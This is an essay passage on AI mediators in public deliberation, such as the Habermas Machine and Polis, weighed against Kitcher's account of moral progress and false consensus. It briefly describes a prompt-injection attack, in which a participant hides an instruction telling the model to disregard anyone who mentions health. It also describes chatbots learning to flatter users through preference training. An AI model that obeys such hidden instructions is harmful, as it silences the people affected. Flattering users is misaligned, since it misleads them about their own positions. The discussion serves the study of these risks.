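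Some systems put the majority first on purpose. The instructions in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tell a model to label each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, and to count the labels. If more than half agree, the consensus statement must agree too. The model also has to summarise everyone's opinions, so the father's objection could still appear, but in a statement that takes the other side. At least this rule is explicit, so residents could read it and object, which would be much harder with a bias that nobody had noticed. Enríquez and colleagues call for research on how to represent diverse views without collapsing them into a false consensus.

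### Objections that nobody makes

A better summary cannot help people who have not objected. The book site BookOwl describes Kitcher's *Moral Progress* as distinguishing problems of exclusion, in which others ignore the complaints of the oppressed, from problems of false consciousness, in which the oppressed have adopted their society's judgments and do not complain.

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* quotes Kitcher's full definition. It relies on "ideals of the self", which are ideas about what sort of person to be and what sort of life to lead. False consciousness arises when three things are true:

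- A community treats some ideals as appropriate for one group but not for others.
- Some of the people denied these ideals could pursue them successfully.
- At least some of those people accept that the ideals are not for them.

In the extreme case, everyone accepts the restriction, so nobody complains. Kitcher's main example is the roles that societies have considered proper for women. If women do not protest, even sympathetic men may conclude that they are content. Ordinary mutual engagement does not correct the mistake, because these men already give weight to what women say they want.

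Suppose the tenants on the street have always believed that only homeowners should decide how it is run, so they endorse whatever the owners prefer. Polis would have no objections from tenants to show, and the Habermas Machine would correctly predict that the tenants will approve of the owners' proposal. The proposal could receive unanimous support and score highly on every measure of approval.

As a remedy, Kitcher proposes that a society regularly review whether it can justify restricting certain ideals to certain groups, even when nobody complains. To decide which restrictions to examine first, it should estimate how much suffering and confinement each would cause if the usual assumptions behind it were wrong. When someone uses such a restriction to argue that a group's complaints do not deserve sympathy, others must also investigate the restriction itself. According to Kellogg, philosophers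 would help ensure that the reviews take place regularly.

Lane doubts that Kitcher is entitled to this remedy. If only the right kind of conversation can make a moral answer correct, and nobody has complained, it is unclear why people should begin a review. Kitcher could reply that the tenants formed their beliefs under unfair conditions, but they might hold the same beliefs after a free discussion. Lane thinks Kitcher must either appeal to a moral standard outside the conversation or give up the duty to look for unvoiced problems, and prefers the second option.

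The difficulty is serious for a theory of what makes moral answers right, but less serious for someone running a consultation. An organiser can ask the tenants privately what they would choose if the decision were theirs, without first knowing that they are mistaken. Asking is worthwhile because it takes little effort and people have misread silence before.

A generative social choice system can already produce statements that nobody submitted, so it could write the missing objections. But it predicts support from what people have said, so it would probably predict that the tenants would reject a statement demanding a say.

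*DOCKET* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compares comments that language models wrote on proposed American regulations with comments from real people and organisations. In the real comments, industry groups mainly raised costs, law firms questioned agencies' legal authority, unions wrote about safety, and individuals had a wide range of concerns. The models' comments were much narrower. Sixty percent of the models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16 percent of the human claims, and only 0.8 percent of the models' claims drew on experience. The father's objection comes from nights in hospital, so it is a kind the models hardly ever wrote.

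### What would have happened to Woolman

John Woolman's doubts about slavery show how weak an important objection can look at first. In the précis, Kitcher recounts how Woolman, a Quaker in colonial America, wrote a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman at his employer's request and afterwards felt "afflicted in his mind". Over the following weeks and months, he thought about the sale, discussed his doubts with other Quakers and argued with convinced defenders of slavery. He became confident that slavery was wrong only after this reflection and debate, and he spent most of his adult life campaigning against it.

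Kitcher stresses that Woolman had no sudden insight. Thousands of people took part in similar transactions without distress, and some, like the minister Cotton Mather, thought people had a duty to acquire slaves. Woolman therefore had good reason to wonder whether his unease meant anything, and he needed to talk with others to find out.

If Woolman and four untroubled Quakers had used the Habermas Machine in the week after the sale, his opinion would have been both hesitant and unusual. In the study of 18 models, either trait made an opinion easier to overlook. The winning draft might have urged masters to treat their slaves kindly. All five could have endorsed that draft, which would have accommodated Woolman's unease while leaving slavery in place.

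The voting rules would not have protected him either, and the woman in the contract would not have had a vote. He would have had one ranking out of five. On Polis, his statement would have scored poorly unless people in every cluster supported it. A slate guarantees nothing to one person unless it has as many statements as there are people in the population. Under the veto rule that Chooi and colleagues propose, one person in five can block a statement only if he prefers more than 80 percent of the alternatives to it.

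This comparison is a little unfair to the tools, because talking to his neighbours did not win them over quickly for Woolman either. A private vote might have shown him that other Quakers were uneasy too and helped him find allies sooner. The greater danger is that a group would treat the endorsed statement as final. Kitcher says that Woolman's great achievement was to start a conversation and keep it going, which he could not have done if each broadly approved statement had ended the discussion.

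Kitcher's 2021 method gives a lone objector the right to have a complaint considered, which a test of broad approval does not. In the principles that Kellogg lists, a situation is provisionally problematic if even one individual resents that the accepted moral framework permits it. An inclusive, well-informed group, committed in advance to some sympathy with the challenger, then decides whether the complaint is urgent enough to investigate. Woolman could have raised the question alone, though he would have needed other people's agreement to settle it. Polis, the Habermas Machine and generative social choice don't require a group to consider a lone objection, although an organiser could add this step by having the group discuss every serious objection before it publishes a statement.

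### Did progress come from conversation or power?

Woolman may be a misleading example, because most victims of injustice could not rely on sympathetic conversation to end it. Kellogg quotes a commentator on Kitcher's *Moral Progress* who argues that much moral progress has been "a history of power", in which the dominant wield power against the oppressed until the oppressed seize some of it. Kellogg asks how Kitcher's method can account for the American Civil War, the Stonewall riot and the campaign for women's suffrage.

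The suffrage campaign is a good test. When Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St Louis in 1872, officials refused, and the all-male Supreme Court ruled against her. Nobody had invited American women to an ideal conversation about the vote. They won a constitutional right to it only in 1920, after decades of campaigning and once their work during the First World War had undermined the claim that they were too fragile for public life.

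In the précis, Kitcher grants that the debate over slavery was "a flawed conversation, one in which different perspectives held unequal power", and that it excluded the slaves themselves. He argues that the conversation still led to progress, because it made people recognise that they had wrongly ignored what slaves wanted. In his later work, according to Kellogg, he treats the exclusion of the suffragists as an error that a better method would correct. He thinks past progress, which was slow and unsteady, could have been faster and more thorough if people had known how to conduct moral inquiry.

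The second part is more convincing. Even if past progress depended on struggle, people could look for a less harmful way to make it, and a group that gains power must still decide how to use it. Kellogg adds that the theory of power struggles does not explain how powerless people manage to seize anything. But the first part overstates the role of conversation. Woolman's conversation helped create a movement, yet it took a war to end slavery in the American South. Calling exclusion a correctable error also does not explain who will make powerful people correct it when they would rather not talk.

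Women's wartime work fits Kellogg's view that shared habits rarely change through talk alone. If Kellogg is right, an objector sometimes has to disrupt ordinary life before others will consider the objection.

A consensus tool can give everyone an equal vote without giving them equal power over what happens next. The council still chooses the question, decides whom to invite and may ignore the result. The tool could even weaken the father's position. If he endorses a statement because it includes one clause about air quality, the council can cite his endorsement when he complains again. If he had refused to take part, he could have organised a protest with a clearer claim that nobody had listened.

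Organisers could give objectors some power by committing in advance to answer them. As *DOCKET* explains, American federal agencies are already required by law to invite public comments on the rules they propose and respond to the significant ones. An official can write such a response without caring about the person who objected, so the duty does not guarantee mutual engagement. But the council would have to answer the father's point about weekend traffic or explain why it was not significant, and the phrase "a balanced approach to traffic" would not meet that requirement.

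## What changes when the mediator is an AI

Kitcher's conditions apply to the people in a conversation, but a mediator can help them meet those conditions. It can tell each person accurately what the others want and prompt them to give those wants some weight. A human mediator on the street might hear about the father's nights in hospital and ask the shopkeeper what she would do about deliveries if the girl were her daughter.

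### Does the mediator need sympathy?

A mediator might do both jobs without caring about anyone. Mutual engagement is a relation among people whose wants are at stake, and the mediator has no stake in the traffic. A letter from the father can move the shopkeeper even though the letter has no feelings. Sympathy can also get in the way, since a mediator with an asthmatic child of her own might press the father's case too hard.

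*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* describes a procedure that could substitute for sympathy. A facilitator tells each side what she understood them to mean, asks whether she is right, and tries again until they feel understood. A language model could follow the same steps, and the father would judge whether it had succeeded.

But mediators also choose what to leave out. The father might mention the hospital, the price of inhalers and the noise of the vans, and someone who has worried about a child will know which to pass on. A language model would probably choose the hospital too, because people have written so much about sick children. It would be harder to trust with an unfamiliar concern, such as Woolman's early unease about slavery.

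Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws on Habermas's theory to give another reason to want more from a mediator. People who seek an understanding can question one another's reasons and revise their own. A chatbot can change its answer when a user objects, but Monti argues that it has no experience of a shared world to test the objection against and cannot question the rules its developers gave it. Users therefore cannot convince a chatbot in the same sense that it may convince them.

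This is a good argument against counting an AI as a participant, but a weaker one against using it as a messenger, because nobody needs to convince a messenger. But the Habermas Machine also drafts compromises, so it does some of the weighing that Kitcher expects sympathetic people to do. A mediator without sympathy is therefore acceptable if the residents themselves weigh the wants and can correct what it passes on.

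### Talking to a machine

If a human mediator brought them together, the shopkeeper and the father would hear each other. An AI mediator usually takes each person's contribution separately, so the shopkeeper explains her deliveries to software. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) reports the experience of Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city. The association tried Polis once and gave it up because it saw no connection between the statements Polis listed as consensus. He believes people can reach consensus only by discussing things in person. This is one organiser's view of a tool that used no language model, but a model that wrote smoother statements would still not give him the discussion he missed.

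Language models could allow more back-and-forth. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggests that participants could ask a model questions about a perspective instead of only reading it. The shopkeeper could then ask when the girl plays outside, which Polis does not allow. But the model could draw only on what the father had already written, and if he had not mentioned playtime, it might make up an answer.

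A chatbot can also flatter people who talk to it in private. In *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, a 2025 panel discussion published by The UnPopulist, Clay Shirky of New York University traced the problem to training. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer and adjust the model to match. People tend to prefer answers that support their views, so the model learns to agree with them. If the father and the shopkeeper each complained about the other to a flattering chatbot, it could tell both that they were being reasonable. The Habermas Machine's models also learned from people's ratings, which may favour pleasant statements over uncomfortable ones.

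Developers can design chatbots to challenge users rather than flatter them. UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, a chatbot that discusses ballot measures. In one mode it argues against the user's position, and in another it asks what would change the user's mind. Its designers are studying whether this improves voters' understanding and the reasons they give for their positions.

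Participants can also steer the machine. Someone could hide an instruction in an opinion, telling the model to disregard anyone who mentions health. A human mediator would find the instruction odd, but a model might follow it. Engineers call this attack prompt injection, and Zaghouani lists protection against it as a requirement for a trustworthy system.

People can also steer the result without any technical trick. On Polis, an issue with many similar statements has more influence on the opinion map. A few residents could submit twenty versions of a complaint about parking and make parking look like the main issue dividing the street. *Opportunities and Risks* suggests giving less weight to statements that closely resemble others. When AI delegates speak for participants, forceful instructions can have a similar effect, as Anthis and colleagues found in their budget experiments.

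### Influence through wording

A mediator's wording can change people's opinions as well as report them. In the trial by Li and colleagues, people who had prepared with a chatbot changed their opinions less during the discussion than the control group did. The total change was similar in both groups, so the chatbot group had probably changed more beforehand. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this early change could have come from either careful reflection or unwanted steering by the AI.

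The chatbot groups also converged most during the discussion. The distance between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 points on average, compared with 0.37 in the control groups. The preparation may have made people more open to one another, or the chatbot may have led all three members to see the issue in the same way. Researchers could test this by using several chatbots that raise the same considerations in different words. If the wording influences people, groups' final opinions should differ depending on which chatbot they used.

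Monti worries about a slower process, which he calls linguistic value capture. In value capture, an idea he takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, a person starts with values that are subtle or only partly formed. An institution then offers an explicit, usually simpler version, and the person comes to reason with that version instead.

Suppose the father wants his daughter to have an ordinary childhood. Every draft uses the term "air quality" for this, and after three rounds he uses it too. The council could then install a monitor, show that pollution is below the legal limit and close the matter, although the girl still cannot play outside.

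Human mediators have favourite phrases too, but a few language models may serve thousands of groups, so their favourites could spread much further. Monti argues philosophically and does not measure the effect. He also cites research which found that the values models express are erratic and vary with language and context. This variation makes a uniform drift less likely, but Monti points out that it also lets developers and expert users choose which values a model expresses.

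There is some evidence that models favour particular positions. *Opportunities and Risks* reports an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, voted on every statement from a 2018 Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its votes were closer to those of the more socially progressive of the two clusters of participants. It also passed less often than that cluster, although a model has no experience of living in the town.

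The more recent *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports that when AI agents representing lawmakers deliberated, their group statements covered a wider range of viewpoints than the parties' official communications did. But the gains were mostly for parties of the left and centre. The models may represent right-wing lawmakers less well, or right-wing parties' official communications may have left out fewer viewpoints to begin with.

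### Who chooses the objective

Someone also has to decide what the mediator should aim for. Zaghouani would make this choice explicit by giving every draft a score:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage is how well the draft reflects each cluster of opinion, and diversity is how well it reflects minority clusters. Erasure is the extent to which the draft omits criticisms that people flagged as important. The four Greek letters are weights.

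Suppose a draft calling for "a balanced approach to traffic" scores 0.9 for endorsement and 0.8 for erasure, while another that mentions the asthma and proposes weekday access scores 0.7 and 0.1. If the drafts are otherwise equal, the vague one wins when only endorsement counts, but the specific one wins once the weight on erasure exceeds about 29 percent of the weight on endorsement. The participants' opinions are the same either way, so whoever sets the weights decides whether the published statement mentions the asthma.

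Zaghouani proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits for the weights before a deliberation begins. That would give residents some control over which draft wins, but none over how a company trained the model that writes the drafts. Monti describes such a company's power as potential domination, a term the philosopher Philip Pettit uses for the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's choices. If the company blocked certain political opinions, for instance, the people affected would have no say. A council could also brief a human mediator to protect the council's interests, but residents could at least question her about it.

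### Patience, speed and equal attention

An AI mediator can be more useful than a human one to people whom ordinary meetings serve badly. It doesn't get tired, so the fortieth resident to write in can receive as much attention as the first, and it will explain a planning document as many times as someone asks. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) highlights the use of language models to simplify official language for migrants, elderly people and people with cognitive disabilities. According to the 2024 study of the Habermas Machine, as Tessler and colleagues later quoted it, the main opportunity is deliberation that is "time-efficient, fair, and scalable", rather than superhuman mediation.

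Consistency is a more doubtful advantage. A model can apply the same procedure to everyone, but changing the model or rewording its instructions can change how it describes people's reasons, as Najera and colleagues found with public comments. A model that gives everyone's writing equal attention may also interpret some people's writing better than others'.

The case for an AI mediator is strongest where there would otherwise be no mediator. The residents of one street can probably find a patient neighbour to run a meeting, but a county that receives thousands of suggestions would struggle to find enough people to read them.

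### Whether people will take part

People who stay away because an AI is involved gain little from these advantages. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans in February 2025 to test whether AI involvement puts people off. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to an AI and three to humans. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and judged the quality of the process, including whether they trusted it and whether people like them would be heard.

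Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that respondents were about 0.15 standard deviations less interested when an AI did the task, and rated the quality about 0.22 standard deviations lower. They call this the AI penalty. In an exploratory comparison of individual tasks, respondents were especially wary of AI that summarised, highlighted, structured or combined arguments, which are an AI mediator's main tasks. Respondents were about as comfortable with AI fact-checking as with human fact-checking, even though language models sometimes invent facts.

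The penalty was small on average but varied between people. It largely disappeared among those who saw great benefits in AI or few risks. It also shrank by about a third for each extra point on a scale of how far people attribute human qualities to AI, such as a personality or a sense of morals. So people may be more willing to take part when they believe the mediator could have sympathy, even if it doesn't need any. An organiser who encouraged that belief would win people's trust by misleading them.

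Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that attitudes to AI could create a new divide in participation. This would be a problem for Kitcher's norm of inclusion. If the father distrusts AI and stays at home, the mediator cannot convey his wants, however accurately it reports everyone else's.

The respondents read about the AI but never used it. That may explain why they were less positive than participants in the Habermas Machine study, who had already agreed to take part and could judge the machine's statements for themselves. But most people who receive an invitation have only a description to judge by, so the penalty may be realistic for recruitment. German attitudes in early 2025 may also differ from attitudes elsewhere or later.

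*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describes a more recent trial of AI-assisted deliberation with about 400 university students in Finland in spring 2026. The researchers separately varied whether AI helped participants learn about the topic and whether it helped integrate their viewpoints, and measured trust, knowledge and attitude change. This design can show whether people who accept AI as a source of information also accept it as a mediator.

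### Language models in Polis

In 2023, members of the non-profit that runs Polis and researchers at Anthropic considered what language models could add to the platform. *Opportunities and Risks* lists the possibilities roughly from low to high risk, starting with sorting statements into topics and summarising results, later covering writing new statements that might win consensus, and ending with predicting people's votes.

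The researchers showed a language model some of a participant's votes and asked how likely the person was to agree with another statement. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, so when it gave a 90 percent chance of agreement, people agreed about 90 percent of the time. The researchers saw this as both a success and a danger, because it could tempt organisers to do without participants. They wrote that replacing whole groups of people with simulations would be catastrophic for deliberation. They also warned that predictions might misrepresent people with unusual combinations of views.

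They then had Claude write consensus statements for Bowling Green, based on its own summary of the 2018 conversation. One was that healthcare and economic opportunity are important for any community. Connor compares these statements with the ten that residents supported most strongly. In those ten, residents complained that developers had too much influence, demanded cheaper internet and wanted officials with a personal interest in a project to abstain from voting on it. Claude's statements mentioned none of these conflicts. Claude mostly described what "we" should do, while the residents mostly asked something of local government or businesses.

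Connor fears that such general statements would create "illusions of consensus", because people could agree with them without agreeing on any action. The comparison is slightly unfair to Claude, because its summary had already lost most of the detail, and today's models can read a whole conversation at once. Residents also didn't vote on Claude's statements, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted them. But the statements show how easily a model can produce consensus by leaving out what people were angry about.

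When a platform adds AI-written statements to a live conversation, people have a right to know that an AI wrote them, but knowing may change how they vote. *Opportunities and Risks* suggests either announcing that the conversation contains such statements but not saying which ones until it ends, or identifying each one immediately after a person has voted on it. The paper leaves open how many such statements a conversation should contain.

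The best-known use of a language model with Polis since then took place in the same county in 2025. According to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), nearly 8,000 residents shared about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on Polis. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, used the Gemini model to sort the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and write a first report. Residents still wrote and voted on the ideas themselves, so the AI's tasks were among the lower-risk ones on the 2023 list. WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project* reports that the project has since inspired a national one called "We the People".

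Human analysis of a Polis conversation used to take dozens of hours. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that AI saved 28 days of work, and that 83 percent of local residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. These are the vendor's own figures, and expecting a better plan is different from feeling understood. The public report, *What Could BG Be?*, discloses that AI categorised the ideas and wrote the summary, which is good practice, but it doesn't disclose what the summary left out.

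Connor writes that Polis does not use language models, but this may be changing. Seminar slides by Simon Wright describe Polis 2.0, in which a language model writes a narrative report during the conversation. The slides list advice to moderators and help with writing statements as later additions. Writing help could be valuable to a hesitant father, but it would also bring the model's vocabulary into the conversation before anyone had voted.

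### When the group is deciding how AI should behave

Groups sometimes use an AI to help decide how AI systems should behave. In the first test of generative social choice, for example, GPT-4 wrote the statements about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. One good reason to consult the public on such questions is that otherwise, as the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* warns, "private defaults become global rules". But if a company's model summarises what the public wants from that model, the company's existing choices may influence the advice it receives about changing them.

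A simple model shows how this effect could build up. Suppose the public wants chatbots to challenge their users at level 6 on a ten-point scale, and the current chatbot does so at level 2. The chatbot summarises a public consultation, its developer trains the next version to match the summary, and that version summarises the next consultation. If *p* is the level the public wants and *x* is the current level, the next level is:

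*x*′ = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wx* + *b*

Here *w* is how strongly the chatbot's present behaviour influences its summary, and *b* is a constant lean in one direction. If *w* is 0.5 and there is no lean, the level rises from 2 to 4, then 5, then 5.5, and approaches the 6 that the public wants. The influence of present behaviour only delays the change. But with a lean of −1, the level settles at 4, two points short. In general, the final gap is *b*/(1 − *w*), which grows as *w* approaches 1.

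The numbers are invented, but an organiser could look for a real gap by polling people directly and comparing their answers with the summary. The poll would not reveal the chatbot's lean if people had gradually come to share it, as Monti's theory of value capture suggests they might. It would therefore be safer to have people write the summary, or to compare summaries by models from several companies.

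### Comparing safeguards

| Safeguard | What it could do on the street | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visible inputs | Let the shopkeeper trace "air quality" back to the father's own words | Neighbours may identify him, and few may look |
| Rival drafts | Show residents that other compromises were possible | The drafts may share the same omissions |
| Human sign-off | Stop the council publishing a statement that residents reject | A majority may approve it over the father's objection |
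| Published dissent | Print the father's objection beneath the statement | Officials may not read it |

Showing people the inputs is the most direct protection against inaccurate reporting. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *The Computational Democracy Project* lists Polis as open-source software, so outsiders can inspect how it calculates consensus. Open code is not enough to explain a sentence written by a language model. Zaghouani therefore suggests removing a person's contribution and generating the sentence again. If the sentence changes, the contribution probably mattered. But if the father and a neighbour both mentioned asthma, removing either contribution might leave the sentence unchanged and wrongly suggest that neither had any influence.

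Before relying on a model as a mediator, organisers can also check it for bias by repeating the experiment in which Claude voted on Polis. For each statement, the researchers compared Claude's probabilities of agreeing, disagreeing and passing with those of each cluster. Organisers could then tell participants which side their own model resembled more. A model that resembled neither side could still write bad summaries, but participants would have some warning of a strong lean.

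Rival drafts are useful only if they differ enough. The Habermas Machine already offers four, but they all come from the same model and are judged by the same kind of simulated election. Instead, one draft could be written to maximise endorsement and another to minimise erasure, or the drafts could come from different companies' models. If one draft mentioned the asthma and another did not, the residents would notice the difference and could ask about it.

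The effect of human sign-off depends on who has to approve the text. Zaghouani's ratification step includes a right of veto. If each resident had a veto, the man who cares only about his parking space could block everything, while a majority vote would not improve the father's position. The few corrections that users of AI delegates made on Habermolt suggest that sign-off can also become a formality. Zaghouani's plan would let people challenge particular clauses as well as approve or reject the text, usually with up to three challenges each per round and a higher limit for people from underrepresented groups. Having another AI approve the text would be a poor substitute for human sign-off, because AI judges consistently overrated language models' answers in research Zaghouani cites.

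Published dissent is the easiest of the four safeguards to provide and comes closest to meeting Kitcher's demand that people deal openly with remaining disagreement. It works best if the objectors write it themselves and no model edits it. The father could then explain that his daughter spends her weekends indoors, without using the term "air quality". If the shopkeeper's side had to write a reply, the two sides would begin to address each other.
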